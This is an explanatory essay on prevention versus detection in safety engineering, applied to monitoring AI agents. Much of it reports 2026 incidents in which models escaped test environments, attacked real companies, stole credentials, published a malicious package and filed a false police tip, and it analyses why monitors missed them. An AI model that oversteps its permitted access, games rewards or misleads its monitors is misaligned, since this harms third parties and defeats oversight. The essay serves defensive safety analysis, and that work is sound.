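Gorbett and colleagues give a small example, using a check that can catch errors without access to the right answers. The check uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so the check misses the error. When the researchers trained probes on both claims in each pair, the check exposed between 5 and 77 percent of the errors that two probes shared, depending on the dataset and the type of probe. For probes trained on only one claim, the range was 20 to 98 percent. Training for consistency can therefore remove contradictions without removing the errors. The experiment used simple classifiers, so it does not establish how large the effect would be in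 a full model.

Developers should still fix the problems that alarms reveal. If an alarm leads the depot's staff to a dirty float and they clean it, the switch remains as good a monitor as before. The danger is in optimizing for fewer alarms without finding out what caused them.

As a precaution, developers can use one monitor for training and keep another solely for evaluation. This works only if the two have different weaknesses, since training against one may otherwise weaken both. After training, developers can also repeat the tests with planted failures, but they will need new examples because the trained model's remaining failures may no longer resemble the old ones.

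## Monitoring and containment at AI developers

AI developers monitor their models during training, in tests before release, and while their own staff and customers use them. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organizations' computers during tests, and the companies' monitors did not stop them. In such a case, a monitor may not cover the activity or may raise the alarm too late. Someone may also misjudge what the monitor shows, or recognize the danger and fail to respond.

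### Blocking monitors and later reviews

Anthropic's monitoring varied widely between the four settings before the break-ins came to light, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

| Setting | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| Training | Automated review of all training tasks, before and during training runs |
| Tests before release | Live monitoring of some high-risk tests, but usually only an automated review of a sample of records afterward |
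| Use by staff | Review of coding agents' records afterward, with isolation or blocking monitors for the most autonomous agents |
| Use by customers | Blocking monitors that check requests and answers for prohibited hacking |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a blocking monitor called auto mode. It checks each action the agent proposes unless a rule already allows it. If auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the program prompts the user to decide what to do. The monitor for prohibited hacking is stricter and ends the session after one flagged turn.

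A monitor that reviews a session after it ends can't stop anything in that session, but its false alarms don't interrupt anyone's work, and it can judge an action by what happened next. This makes it practical for large volumes of ordinary work, while a blocking monitor is more useful where a single action could do serious harm. OpenAI combines several layers, including reviews of its internal coding agents' sessions after they end and monitoring of whole runs by long-running models, according to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

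When testers measure a model's hacking ability, they switch off the monitors that would stop a customer, because they need to know what the model can do without safeguards. These monitors would also flag so much of the exercise that the test could hardly proceed. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on containment, keeping the test machines off the internet.

### Four break-ins during hacking tests

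In the tests that went wrong, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, the machines had an open internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July, and Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth.

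The fourth incident was the earliest. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could no longer reach its target and tried to abort the task. The attempt failed, and the model went on to break into the systems of unrelated organizations. It tried to abort seven more times. A person could have learned from any of these attempts that something was wrong with the test.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because a website had the same name as the fictional target. It extracted passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

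Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI's own security system removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. One system belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database.

An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time.

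### How Anthropic found the break-ins

None of Anthropic's own monitors prompted the search. It began after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The Opus 4.6 version breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents begins |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped from a test |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts to search its records and stops all its hacking tests |
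| July 24 | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and starts contacting the three organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

The earliest of the three incidents went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and the January incident for at least six months. Anthropic started notifying those affected three days after it had found all three. The two organizations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions either.

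The initial failure was a gap in coverage. In early April, Anthropic had recognized that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It wrote that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of test records.

The four incidents involved seven runs in total. If reviewers pick 1 percent of all runs at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the seven is

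1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.07, or 7 percent

A 10 percent sample raises the chance that reviewers see the problem to 52 percent, and a 95 percent chance requires a sample of about 35 percent. Reviewers must also recognize the problem when they see it. Checking directly whether the test machine had internet access would have been much easier. Before each run, a program could have tried to load a public web page from the machine and stopped the test if the page loaded.

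Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to search the records, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The January incident was among the missing runs, so reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have found it.

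The company then searched about 481 million records, including other kinds of tests, training tasks and logs of agents working for other agents. A simple first stage checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records, or about 2 percent, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small check on the search. Even if they were a random sample of all such incidents, four successes in four attempts would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. All four also came from tests that one company had built and involved the same kind of mistake. An incident of another kind might leave different traces.

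The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could afford such a search. Complete, well-labeled records would make it cheaper. If Anthropic had known exactly which runs had internet access, it could have started with those.

### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic later ran several monitors over the records of the three incidents from its July report. The results show how each monitor might have performed if it had been switched on:

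| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking monitor for prohibited hacking | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |
| Auto mode (blocking) | 55% of actions denied | 66% denied | 7% denied |
| After-the-fact monitor | About 50% of actions flagged | About 1% flagged | Flagged, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The monitor for prohibited hacking would have ended all three runs almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the monitor flagged many turns before the model had reached the internet. It was responding to hacking in general and would also have flagged a properly sealed test. This is good evidence that the monitor would stop a customer from using Claude for such an attack, but it does not show that the monitor can tell a real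 target from a fictional one.

Auto mode failed to block most of the research model's actions. Auto mode's instructions told it not to block the intended activities of such an exercise, and this run looked unusually normal. A denial rate of 7 percent is too low to stop the model, which can still carry out the other 93 percent of its actions, but it might be high enough to alert a person. Auto mode would have denied over 80 of the run's more than 1,200 actions, and a person could have investigated the first few. Whether that works depends on how many actions auto mode would deny in a harmless test.

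The after-the-fact monitor misjudged Mythos 5's attack as permitted. It reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and it relied on Mythos 5's repeated claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions instead of 1 percent. The model's mistaken account had caused the monitor to fail too, much as in a common-cause failure.

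If the reasoning were removed from every record, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's run, which it flagged only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A developer could instead run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and examine any run that either version flags. This would roughly double the cost of monitoring and add false alarms, but it would have caught all three incidents.

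Anthropic's investigators had made a similar error in July. They relied on the models' written reasoning and concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. It withdrew this interpretation in September. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown single results from the run without the preceding context, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. Adding clearer evidence that the internet was real did not change the model's behavior much until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased toward continuing the task.

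After the incidents, Anthropic built a blocking monitor to detect escapes from test environments. It reliably caught the behavior in these records. This test was necessary but easy, because the monitor's designers already knew what had happened. Tests on kinds of escape they had not seen would be more informative.

### Ten days at OpenAI

OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A Reuters report carried by CTech dates the escape to about July 9 and the intrusion to July 11–13. Hugging Face itself detected the attack. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own agent was responsible, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

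According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face on July 20. The decisive failure was delay, because preventing the intrusion required an alarm within about two days of the escape, and OpenAI took about ten to identify the attack. By then the agent had long finished its 17,600 actions, most of which had failed (Fortune, 2026). It had run its destructive commands only in a mode that simulates their effect.

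Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had some evidence of the danger well before July 9. The company may have misjudged that evidence or failed to respond to it adequately.

During limited internal use of a long-running model, OpenAI staff saw kinds of failure that its tests had missed, and the company paused access. It restored limited access after adding tests, training the model further and increasing monitoring. Because few people were using the model, OpenAI had time to find these problems before any wider release.

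### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case.

The police learned of Claude's false tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so a filter outside Anthropic's control kept the error from reaching investigators.

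Monitoring fell short on both coverage and delay in this case. No monitor stopped the model from submitting the form, and the warning came too late to have helped if the tip had reached a detective. A blocking monitor might have had an easier task here than in the hacking tests, because submitting a form is a distinct step. A test that only needs to show that a model can fill in a form can stop just before submission.

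The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some involved websites of federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and reports that they had minimal effects. The search of 481 million records ruled out only further incidents as severe as the four break-ins, so these cases were not necessarily misses.

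### Warning signs during training

A developer can also look for the causes of such behavior before testing a model. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If a flawed task lets the model earn the reward without doing the work, training can teach it to cheat, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training a model called Mythos Preview. The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when the task had never mentioned one, a habit it had apparently picked up from tasks that did. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic detected these behaviors early enough to remove both them and their cause. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned the habits.

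By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning from the monitors that read it. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and reinstated them only after repairing them. Many of these problems may have been harmless, but the ordinary checks had missed all of them.

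Human reviewers also dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training for longer. Such errors can leave more flawed tasks in training than the monitor's misses do. Suppose 100 tasks are flawed, the monitor flags 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags. Then 18 flawed tasks remain because of the reviewers and 10 because the monitor missed them. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags by giving them some tasks with known flaws.

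Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so the tests could not settle which version was better aligned. Anthropic chose the version without the tasks because staff found it more usable. It now considers that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a halfway point with a wider range of such tasks, and the resulting model showed less biased reasoning than the final Mythos 5.

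To test how much damage flawed tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the company's eight ordinary models ever did. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce this behavior if they are concentrated enough, but not that they caused the break-ins. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Axios reports that OpenAI's investigation also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the Hugging Face incident.

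### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused hacking tests by outside companies and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still paused pending review at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed or paused some work but neither was stopping altogether.

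The new blocking monitor checks for models that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape, or unexpectedly reach the internet. It blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person. Anthropic used a modified version during training, designed so that the model would not learn to evade it. It also extended after-the-fact monitoring to nearly all of its staff's use of agents.

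Outside companies that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of practices:

- They keep the test machines off the internet by default and verify this before every test.
- They have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for a way around it.
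- They phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims that may turn out to be false.
- They run a live monitor that knows the limits of the exercise and ends any run that exceeds them.

The list covers prevention, detection and containment, and several items would have helped with the break-ins. The January run, for example, began to go wrong when the model could no longer reach its target. But keeping machines off the internet doesn't work for tests that need access. In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers deliberately gave it access. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work out with its partners whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

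Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations after the further cases in October. This prevents tests from affecting real websites, but it also makes them less realistic, which matters because the models behave differently when they believe that nothing is real. In a simulated version of the break-ins, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, and the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Such tests can't establish how often these models would do the same on the real internet, so Anthropic will still need monitors when the models are used there.

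Anthropic published its findings in July, August, September and October, and released a full record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could study it. It has also signed an agreement that gives METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation. The investigation is important because most of the evidence about how Anthropic's monitors performed comes from the company itself.

### Plans for a loss of control

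The incidents are also a test of proposals about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. The incidents were milder than the cases those proposals address. Anthropic's models worked alone on their assigned tasks, and the company found no attempts to conceal their actions. A system that deleted its records or copied itself elsewhere would be much harder to find.

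Carlucci and colleagues require oversight to be faster than the agent. Anthropic's new blocking monitor can meet this requirement in test environments because it stops an action before anyone has to approve a shutdown. Reviews after a session ends are too slow to meet it. Carlucci and colleagues' fallback is to hold back the agent's output, which works for code that awaits approval but not for a model that can reach the internet, since that model can act without waiting for approval.

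Other proposals concern what a company must tell outsiders. OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, and the EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents. The Next Web observes that all such duties begin only when the company knows what happened. The earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's July report went undiscovered for at least 12 weeks, and notification followed three days after discovery. A reporting deadline would have shortened only those three days. To speed up discovery, a rule could require developers to keep complete records of high-risk tests and search them on a fixed schedule, with planted incidents to check that the search works.

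A response plan must also address effects that continue after the agent has stopped. The quarantine that Barrett and colleagues proposed would remove an agent's unverified code from its own company's product. It would not have removed Mythos 5's package from 15 computers owned by third parties or invalidated the stolen credentials. Only the owners of those systems can do that, and someone has to reach them first. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organizations when it published its July report, three days after it had started making contact.

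## Prevention or detection: the arguments

A company with a limited safety budget has to decide how much to spend on making failures rarer and how much on catching them. The break-ins during AI tests could support spending on either. Anthropic could have prevented them by disconnecting the test machines from the internet, or stopped them with a monitor that detected the connection. Engineers in the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries have argued about similar choices for decades.

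### The case for prevention

Safety engineers usually put prevention first. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, also known as Guide 51, ranks the ways to reduce a risk:

1. Inherently safe design, which changes the product itself to remove a hazard or reduce the risk
2. Guards and protective devices
3. Information for users

Design comes first because its effects are likely to last. Guards can fail, people can get around them, and users may not follow instructions. At the depot, the switch near the rim is a protective device, and a sign telling the operator to watch the gauge is information. Storing only diesel would be a design change. Diesel gives off far less vapor than gasoline, so an overflow would be much less likely to cause an explosion, even if the gauge, the switch and the operator all failed.

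The ranking does not put every preventive measure above every monitor. Cleaning the float is preventive, but it depends on someone following the maintenance plan, so an automatic shut-off may be more dependable. The guide also requires protective devices where a better design cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough.

The best-known advocate of inherently safer design was the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, explains that engineers began to study the subject systematically after 1974, when a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, caused an explosion that killed 28 people. Plants of this type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because most of the raw material passed through without reacting and had to go around again. A more efficient reaction would have needed far less of it. Kletz's principle was that "what you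 don't have, can't leak", and there are four main ways to apply it:

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Use less of the hazardous material | React chemicals in a long, thin tube instead of a large vessel |
| Use a safer material | Purify helium with silica gel instead of carbon, which can explode if it absorbs oxygen |
| Use the material in a less hazardous form | Absorb nitroglycerine in an inert solid, as in dynamite |
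| Remove hazardous equipment or operations | Pump lime into a column instead of opening a hatch through which ammonia can escape |

Kletz also distinguished inherent safety from protection that works without being turned on. A water spray against fire needs someone or something to turn it on. Fireproof insulation doesn't, but it can fall off, or workers may remove it for maintenance and not put it back. Using a material that cannot burn is inherently safer because it avoids both problems.

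The strongest example is the 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant made this toxic chemical only to turn it into something else. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* points out that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used it as it was made, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Better alarms would not have reduced the amount stored. Many companies cut their stocks of such chemicals within a year of the leak.

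Kletz acknowledged that no single method works everywhere and that these designs do not make a plant absolutely safe. A new design can also create new problems. For example, an invention called Higee separates liquids in a compact rotating machine, which holds less material than a tall column but has more moving parts. It could halve the cost of the distillation equipment, but that equipment was a small share of a project's total cost, and managers did not want to risk delays for the saving.

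Timing also favors prevention, because a fault detected late may cost too much to fix. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, estimates that designers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety while they are still developing the concept. Later changes cost more. Early in the Atlas F missile program, four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months. The investigations found serious deficiencies throughout the system, but correcting them would have cost so much that the US Air Force retired the missiles after less than two years, though it had planned to use them for at least ten.

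People who trust a monitor may also put less effort into prevention. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), in *Variability*, expect this in organizations that believe their staff will cope with whatever happens. A switch that stops 80 percent of overflows loses its benefit if the depot neglects the float and the gauge jams five times as often. Ale and colleagues support their claim with reasoning, not measurements, but staff at Buncefield kept filling tanks even though a gauge stuck about once a week. A depot could detect such a decline by counting how often the switch has to act.

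### The case for detection and recovery

Prevention usually requires knowing what to prevent. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished "anticipation", the effort to predict and prevent dangers, from "resilience", the ability to cope with them once they appear. He argued that resilience is the better strategy when people do not know which dangers they face.

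Suppose a company faces 100 possible dangers, all equally likely and equally harmful, and exactly one of them will occur. Preventing each one costs $1 million, and the company has $10 million. If it spends the money on prevention, it has a 10 percent chance of preventing the danger that would have occurred, so it avoids 10 percent of the damage on average. If it instead spends the money on spare equipment and an emergency team that would halve the damage from any of the dangers, it avoids 50 percent. But if the company knew which danger was coming, it could prevent all the damage for $1 million. Wildavsky accepted this and favored anticipation for dangers that people understand and can predict.

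Wildavsky also argued that precautions can do harm. A regulator that delays a drug for further tests may spare patients a side effect, but other patients go without treatment in the meantime. The regulator will hear about the side effects of a drug it approved too early, but seldom about the people a delayed drug would have saved.

The main difficulty with relying on errors is that somebody has to survive them to learn from them. Ale and colleagues give the example of a highway bridge. Society can rebuild a collapsed bridge and is in that sense resilient, but that does not mean people should accept a high chance of collapse. An error that a country can easily recover from may still kill people or bankrupt a company.

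Resilience engineering applies similar ideas to the workplace. One of its founders, Erik Hollnagel, contrasted a traditional "Safety-I", which studies what goes wrong, with a "Safety-II", which studies how people keep systems working by adjusting to changing conditions. Some evidence supports this view. Ale and colleagues point to protests in which workers slow production by following every rule to the letter, so normal work must depend on some flexibility. They also note that accident reports show which deviations from the rules preceded accidents, but not how often the same deviations did no harm. Finding out whether a deviation is dangerous therefore requires studying ordinary work as well.

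Leveson rejects both halves of Hollnagel's contrast. Leveson says safety engineers have worked to remove hazards in advance for at least 70 years, so Hollnagel's picture of "Safety-I" as mainly reacting to accidents is a straw man. Leveson calls it "the most dangerous approach" to wait until a system is running and then expect its operators to deal with hazards. Leveson argues that flexibility has to be part of the design of the whole system, because operators can't improvise with equipment or information that the designers never gave them.

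Leveson is promoting a rival approach, but also reports that Hollnagel recommends keeping the traditional methods alongside the new one, so the two disagree less about what to do than the tone of the criticism suggests. Leveson's criticism is still sound when a company uses its operators' skill as a reason not to address a known hazard. It is much weaker against automatic detection that designers plan from the start.

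### Five premises

These general arguments don't settle how to handle a particular failure. Someone who wants to rely on detection for it needs five things to be true:

1. The failure can still happen after reasonable prevention.
2. It produces a sign that a monitor can detect.
3. The sign appears early enough to act on.
4. The response works, and people use it.
5. The harm done by then is tolerable.

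Few engineers would dispute that some failures happen despite prevention, and ISO/IEC state that every product carries some residual risk. The argument's weak point is the word "reasonable", because a company may call a hazard unavoidable when it has only become used to it. The managers at Bhopal could have asked why they needed the methyl isocyanate tank. Before relying on detection, a company should show that it cannot do without the hazard, or that removing it would cost too much or create a worse one. Companies can often show this. Kletz notes, for example, that even inherently safer nuclear reactors produce radioactive by-products.

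A failure may also look exactly like normal operation. Three kinds of factory inspection missed the flaw in the F-111's wing, and an AI model that concealed a dangerous ability would give testers little evidence of it. Designers can sometimes make such a failure detectable, as when the depot sends a current through its switch, and they can test the monitor with planted failures. But preventive measures can also fail unnoticed, as they did when Anthropic wrongly believed that its test machines were offline.

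A warning sign that usually comes early may come too late for the faults that still cause accidents. Suppose that nine faults in ten take a day to cause harm and the tenth takes a minute. An alarm that sounds after an hour lets staff stop 90 percent of faults, but the fast ones cause all the remaining accidents, and sounding the alarm after half an hour would prevent none of them. Designers can slow the process down or hold each action until a check is complete, but this works only if the fault can be detected before it causes harm.

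The response to an alarm often gets less testing than the alarm itself, because a realistic test interrupts work. The response may also be weakest when people need it most. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates AI agents whose reviewers can check only a limited number of actions. When an attack makes many actions suspicious at once, the reviewers check a smaller share of them. Automatic responses avoid this bottleneck. Leveson reports that nuclear engineers try to ensure that safety does not ultimately depend on staff acting correctly in an accident. However, an automatic response will also act on false alarms.

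Finally, harm that a company finds tolerable may not be tolerable to the people who suffer it. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk by the current values of society, so a company that saves money by skipping prevention should not be the only judge. The amount of harm matters too. A depot may accept losing 5 cubic meters of fuel before an alarm sounds if this happens once in ten years, but not every month. Compensation can settle many cases of small, reversible damage, but it cannot undo a death.

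### Comparing the two in numbers

All five premises have to hold, and a monitor that does fairly well at every step can still let many failures through. Suppose that 1,000 failures would each cause harm if nobody intervened:

| Step | Success rate | Failures still on course to be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the failure | 99% | 990 |
| It detects the failure | 95% | 941 |
| The alarm comes in time | 90% | 846 |
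| The response works | 95% | 804 |

About 80 percent of the failures are harmless, which leaves 196 that cause harm. The rates can be multiplied even if the steps are related, because each rate applies only to failures that passed the previous step.

The managers could improve one step, improve all of them, or prevent some of the failures:

| Change | Failures that cause harm |
|---|---|
| None | 196 |
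| Raise detection from 95% to 99% | 162 |
| Raise timeliness from 90% to 99% | 115 |
| Halve the number of failures | 98 |
| Raise all four steps to 99% | 39 |
| Halve the failures and raise all four steps to 99% | 20 |

Raising detection to 99 percent eliminates four-fifths of the monitor's misses but reduces harmful failures only from about 20 to 16 percent of the original 1,000. Halving the number of failures reduces the harmful ones to about 10 percent. But making every step 99 percent reliable does as much good as preventing 80 percent of the failures, and in some systems it may be cheaper. Managers can compare the cost of any improvement with the cost of preventing an equivalent share of failures. Raising detection to 99 percent, for example, does as much good here as preventing 17 percent of them.

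The figure for halving assumes that prevention removes half of the failures the monitor would stop and half of those it would not. If the monitor would have stopped all 500 prevented failures anyway, 196 others would still cause harm. Preventing only those 196 would eliminate the harm. Managers should therefore aim prevention at failures that are hard to detect or too fast to stop, even if other failures are more common.

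### A slow leak and an irreversible event

The comparison also treats every failure as a single event that causes either its full harm or none. A slow leak is different, because the harm builds up gradually and the monitor has several chances to detect it.

Suppose the depot's tank leaks 12 cubic meters a day, and each daily check has an 80 percent chance of finding the leak. On average the staff find it after 1/0.8 = 1.25 days, when 15 cubic meters have escaped. Without the check, 400 cubic meters would escape before the level fell to its lower limit. A check that misses the leak one day in five therefore prevents about 96 percent of the loss, if the misses are independent from one day to the next.

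Suppose a monitor has a single chance to stop an AI agent from deleting the only copy of a database. If it has the same 80 percent success rate, one in five attempted deletions succeeds and causes the full loss. If the agent would otherwise have a one in 1,000 chance of deleting the database each year, the monitor lowers this to one in 5,000.

If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of deleting the data, an owner who can accept only a one-in-a-million chance of losing it needs a monitor that misses no more than one deletion in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 planted deletions without a miss. It is probably easier to keep a second copy where the agent cannot reach it.

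### Whether monitoring reduces the risk from AI

Ziosi and colleagues argue that monitoring an AI system mainly supports detection and escalation and does less to reduce risk directly. Its value depends on whether the signals lead to timely action, such as human review, restricted access or a return to an earlier version. This is true of any monitor that only reports, including a smoke alarm. It is a good reason to judge monitoring and the response together, but it does not show that the two together do little to reduce risk.

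Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, make a much stronger claim. They present a proof that no amount of review or ability to undo actions can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

The proof concerns the average loss in the worst 1 percent of an agent's sessions. In their example, a catastrophic action costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59 percent of sessions. All of these fall within the worst 1 percent, so the average loss there is at least

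$50,000 × 0.0059 / 0.01 ≈ $30,000

The company in the example accepts no more than $2,500. Since review does not change the $30,000, the company can meet its limit only by preventing catastrophic actions.

Nagaraj and Lee's argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on their assumption that only prevention, and not review, reduces catastrophic losses. They acknowledge that if review can block a catastrophic action with probability q, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − q. Review can then partly replace prevention, and they say that their claim needs defending for each system and is not a universal law. Their later result in the same work that no live monitoring changes the chance of an irreversible event also depends on a special assumption.

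We can work out how good such a monitor would have to be. Most catastrophic losses in the example are well above $50,000, and the simulated average in the worst 1 percent of sessions is about $148,000. To bring this down to $2,500, a monitor would have to block

1 − 2,500/148,000 ≈ 98.3 percent

of the catastrophic actions, and slightly more to leave room for other losses. The solution that Nagaraj and Lee calculate removes about 99 percent of the catastrophic risk through prevention. In this formula, blocking 99 percent of the actions would work equally well.

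The simulation does allow review to block actions, and it shows why that standard is hard to meet. Reviewers stop 90 percent of the harmful actions they examine but cannot examine everything. Even at the highest level of review, about 6.6 sessions in 10,000 still end in a catastrophic action, or 660 a year for a service with a million sessions a year. These figures are illustrative and do not measure how often real agents cause such losses. They are still a good reason not to rely on a mediocre reviewer for a very common task with irreversible consequences.

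Nagaraj and Lee also argue that prevention lasts longer. If developers remove a dangerous ability completely, it stays removed however capable AI becomes, whereas they have to keep improving their monitors as attackers get better. This is a strong reason to choose prevention where both are practical, provided the ability is actually gone.

### When a monitor blocks the action

A blocking monitor both detects and prevents. If an agent proposes to delete a database and the monitor stops it, the monitor has detected a fault in the agent and prevented the loss of the data. The proof by Nagaraj and Lee applies to a monitor that reviews the deletion afterward, but not to one that blocks it beforehand.

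Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, build a whole approach on such monitors. They argue that trying to prove an AI controller safe is often impractical and restricts what it can do. Engineers can instead let the AI run a machine while a separate monitor watches the machine's condition. At each step, the monitor decides whether the AI or an older, well-tested controller will be in charge next. Where there is no other safety system, engineers have to show that

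- the monitor detects when the machine leaves its permitted range, and switches controllers before the machine becomes unsafe,
- the older controller can then keep the machine safe, and
- neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the older controller from doing so.

For example, the depot might let an AI system run its pump to save electricity, and hand the pump back to the old controller whenever the level passes 90 percent. If the level rises by 10 percentage points an hour, the controller has an hour to stop the pump. The AI system can behave oddly below 90 percent without endangering anyone. But both the monitor and the old controller need a working measurement of the level, so a jammed gauge would make both fail.

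Monitoring works well for machines that change slowly and have a clear safe range. It is harder to apply to an agent that writes software or browses the internet, because no single measurement, such as a fuel level, can define its permitted behavior. The monitor has to interpret the agent's actions, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Removing a permission blocks an action without requiring a judgment about whether it looks suspicious. However, an agent with no permission to delete databases cannot do so even when a deletion would be useful. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions through a separate process with its own authorization, which keeps them possible without leaving them to the agent.

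Many agents have far broader permissions than their tasks require. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade one of its maintainers to approve a contribution. The test environment already allowed these actions, so the agents did not have to escape from it. A rule that let them read web pages but not submit anything might have prevented both the attempt and the campaign, although a site can be set up so that just opening a link triggers an action.

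### AI that is safe by design

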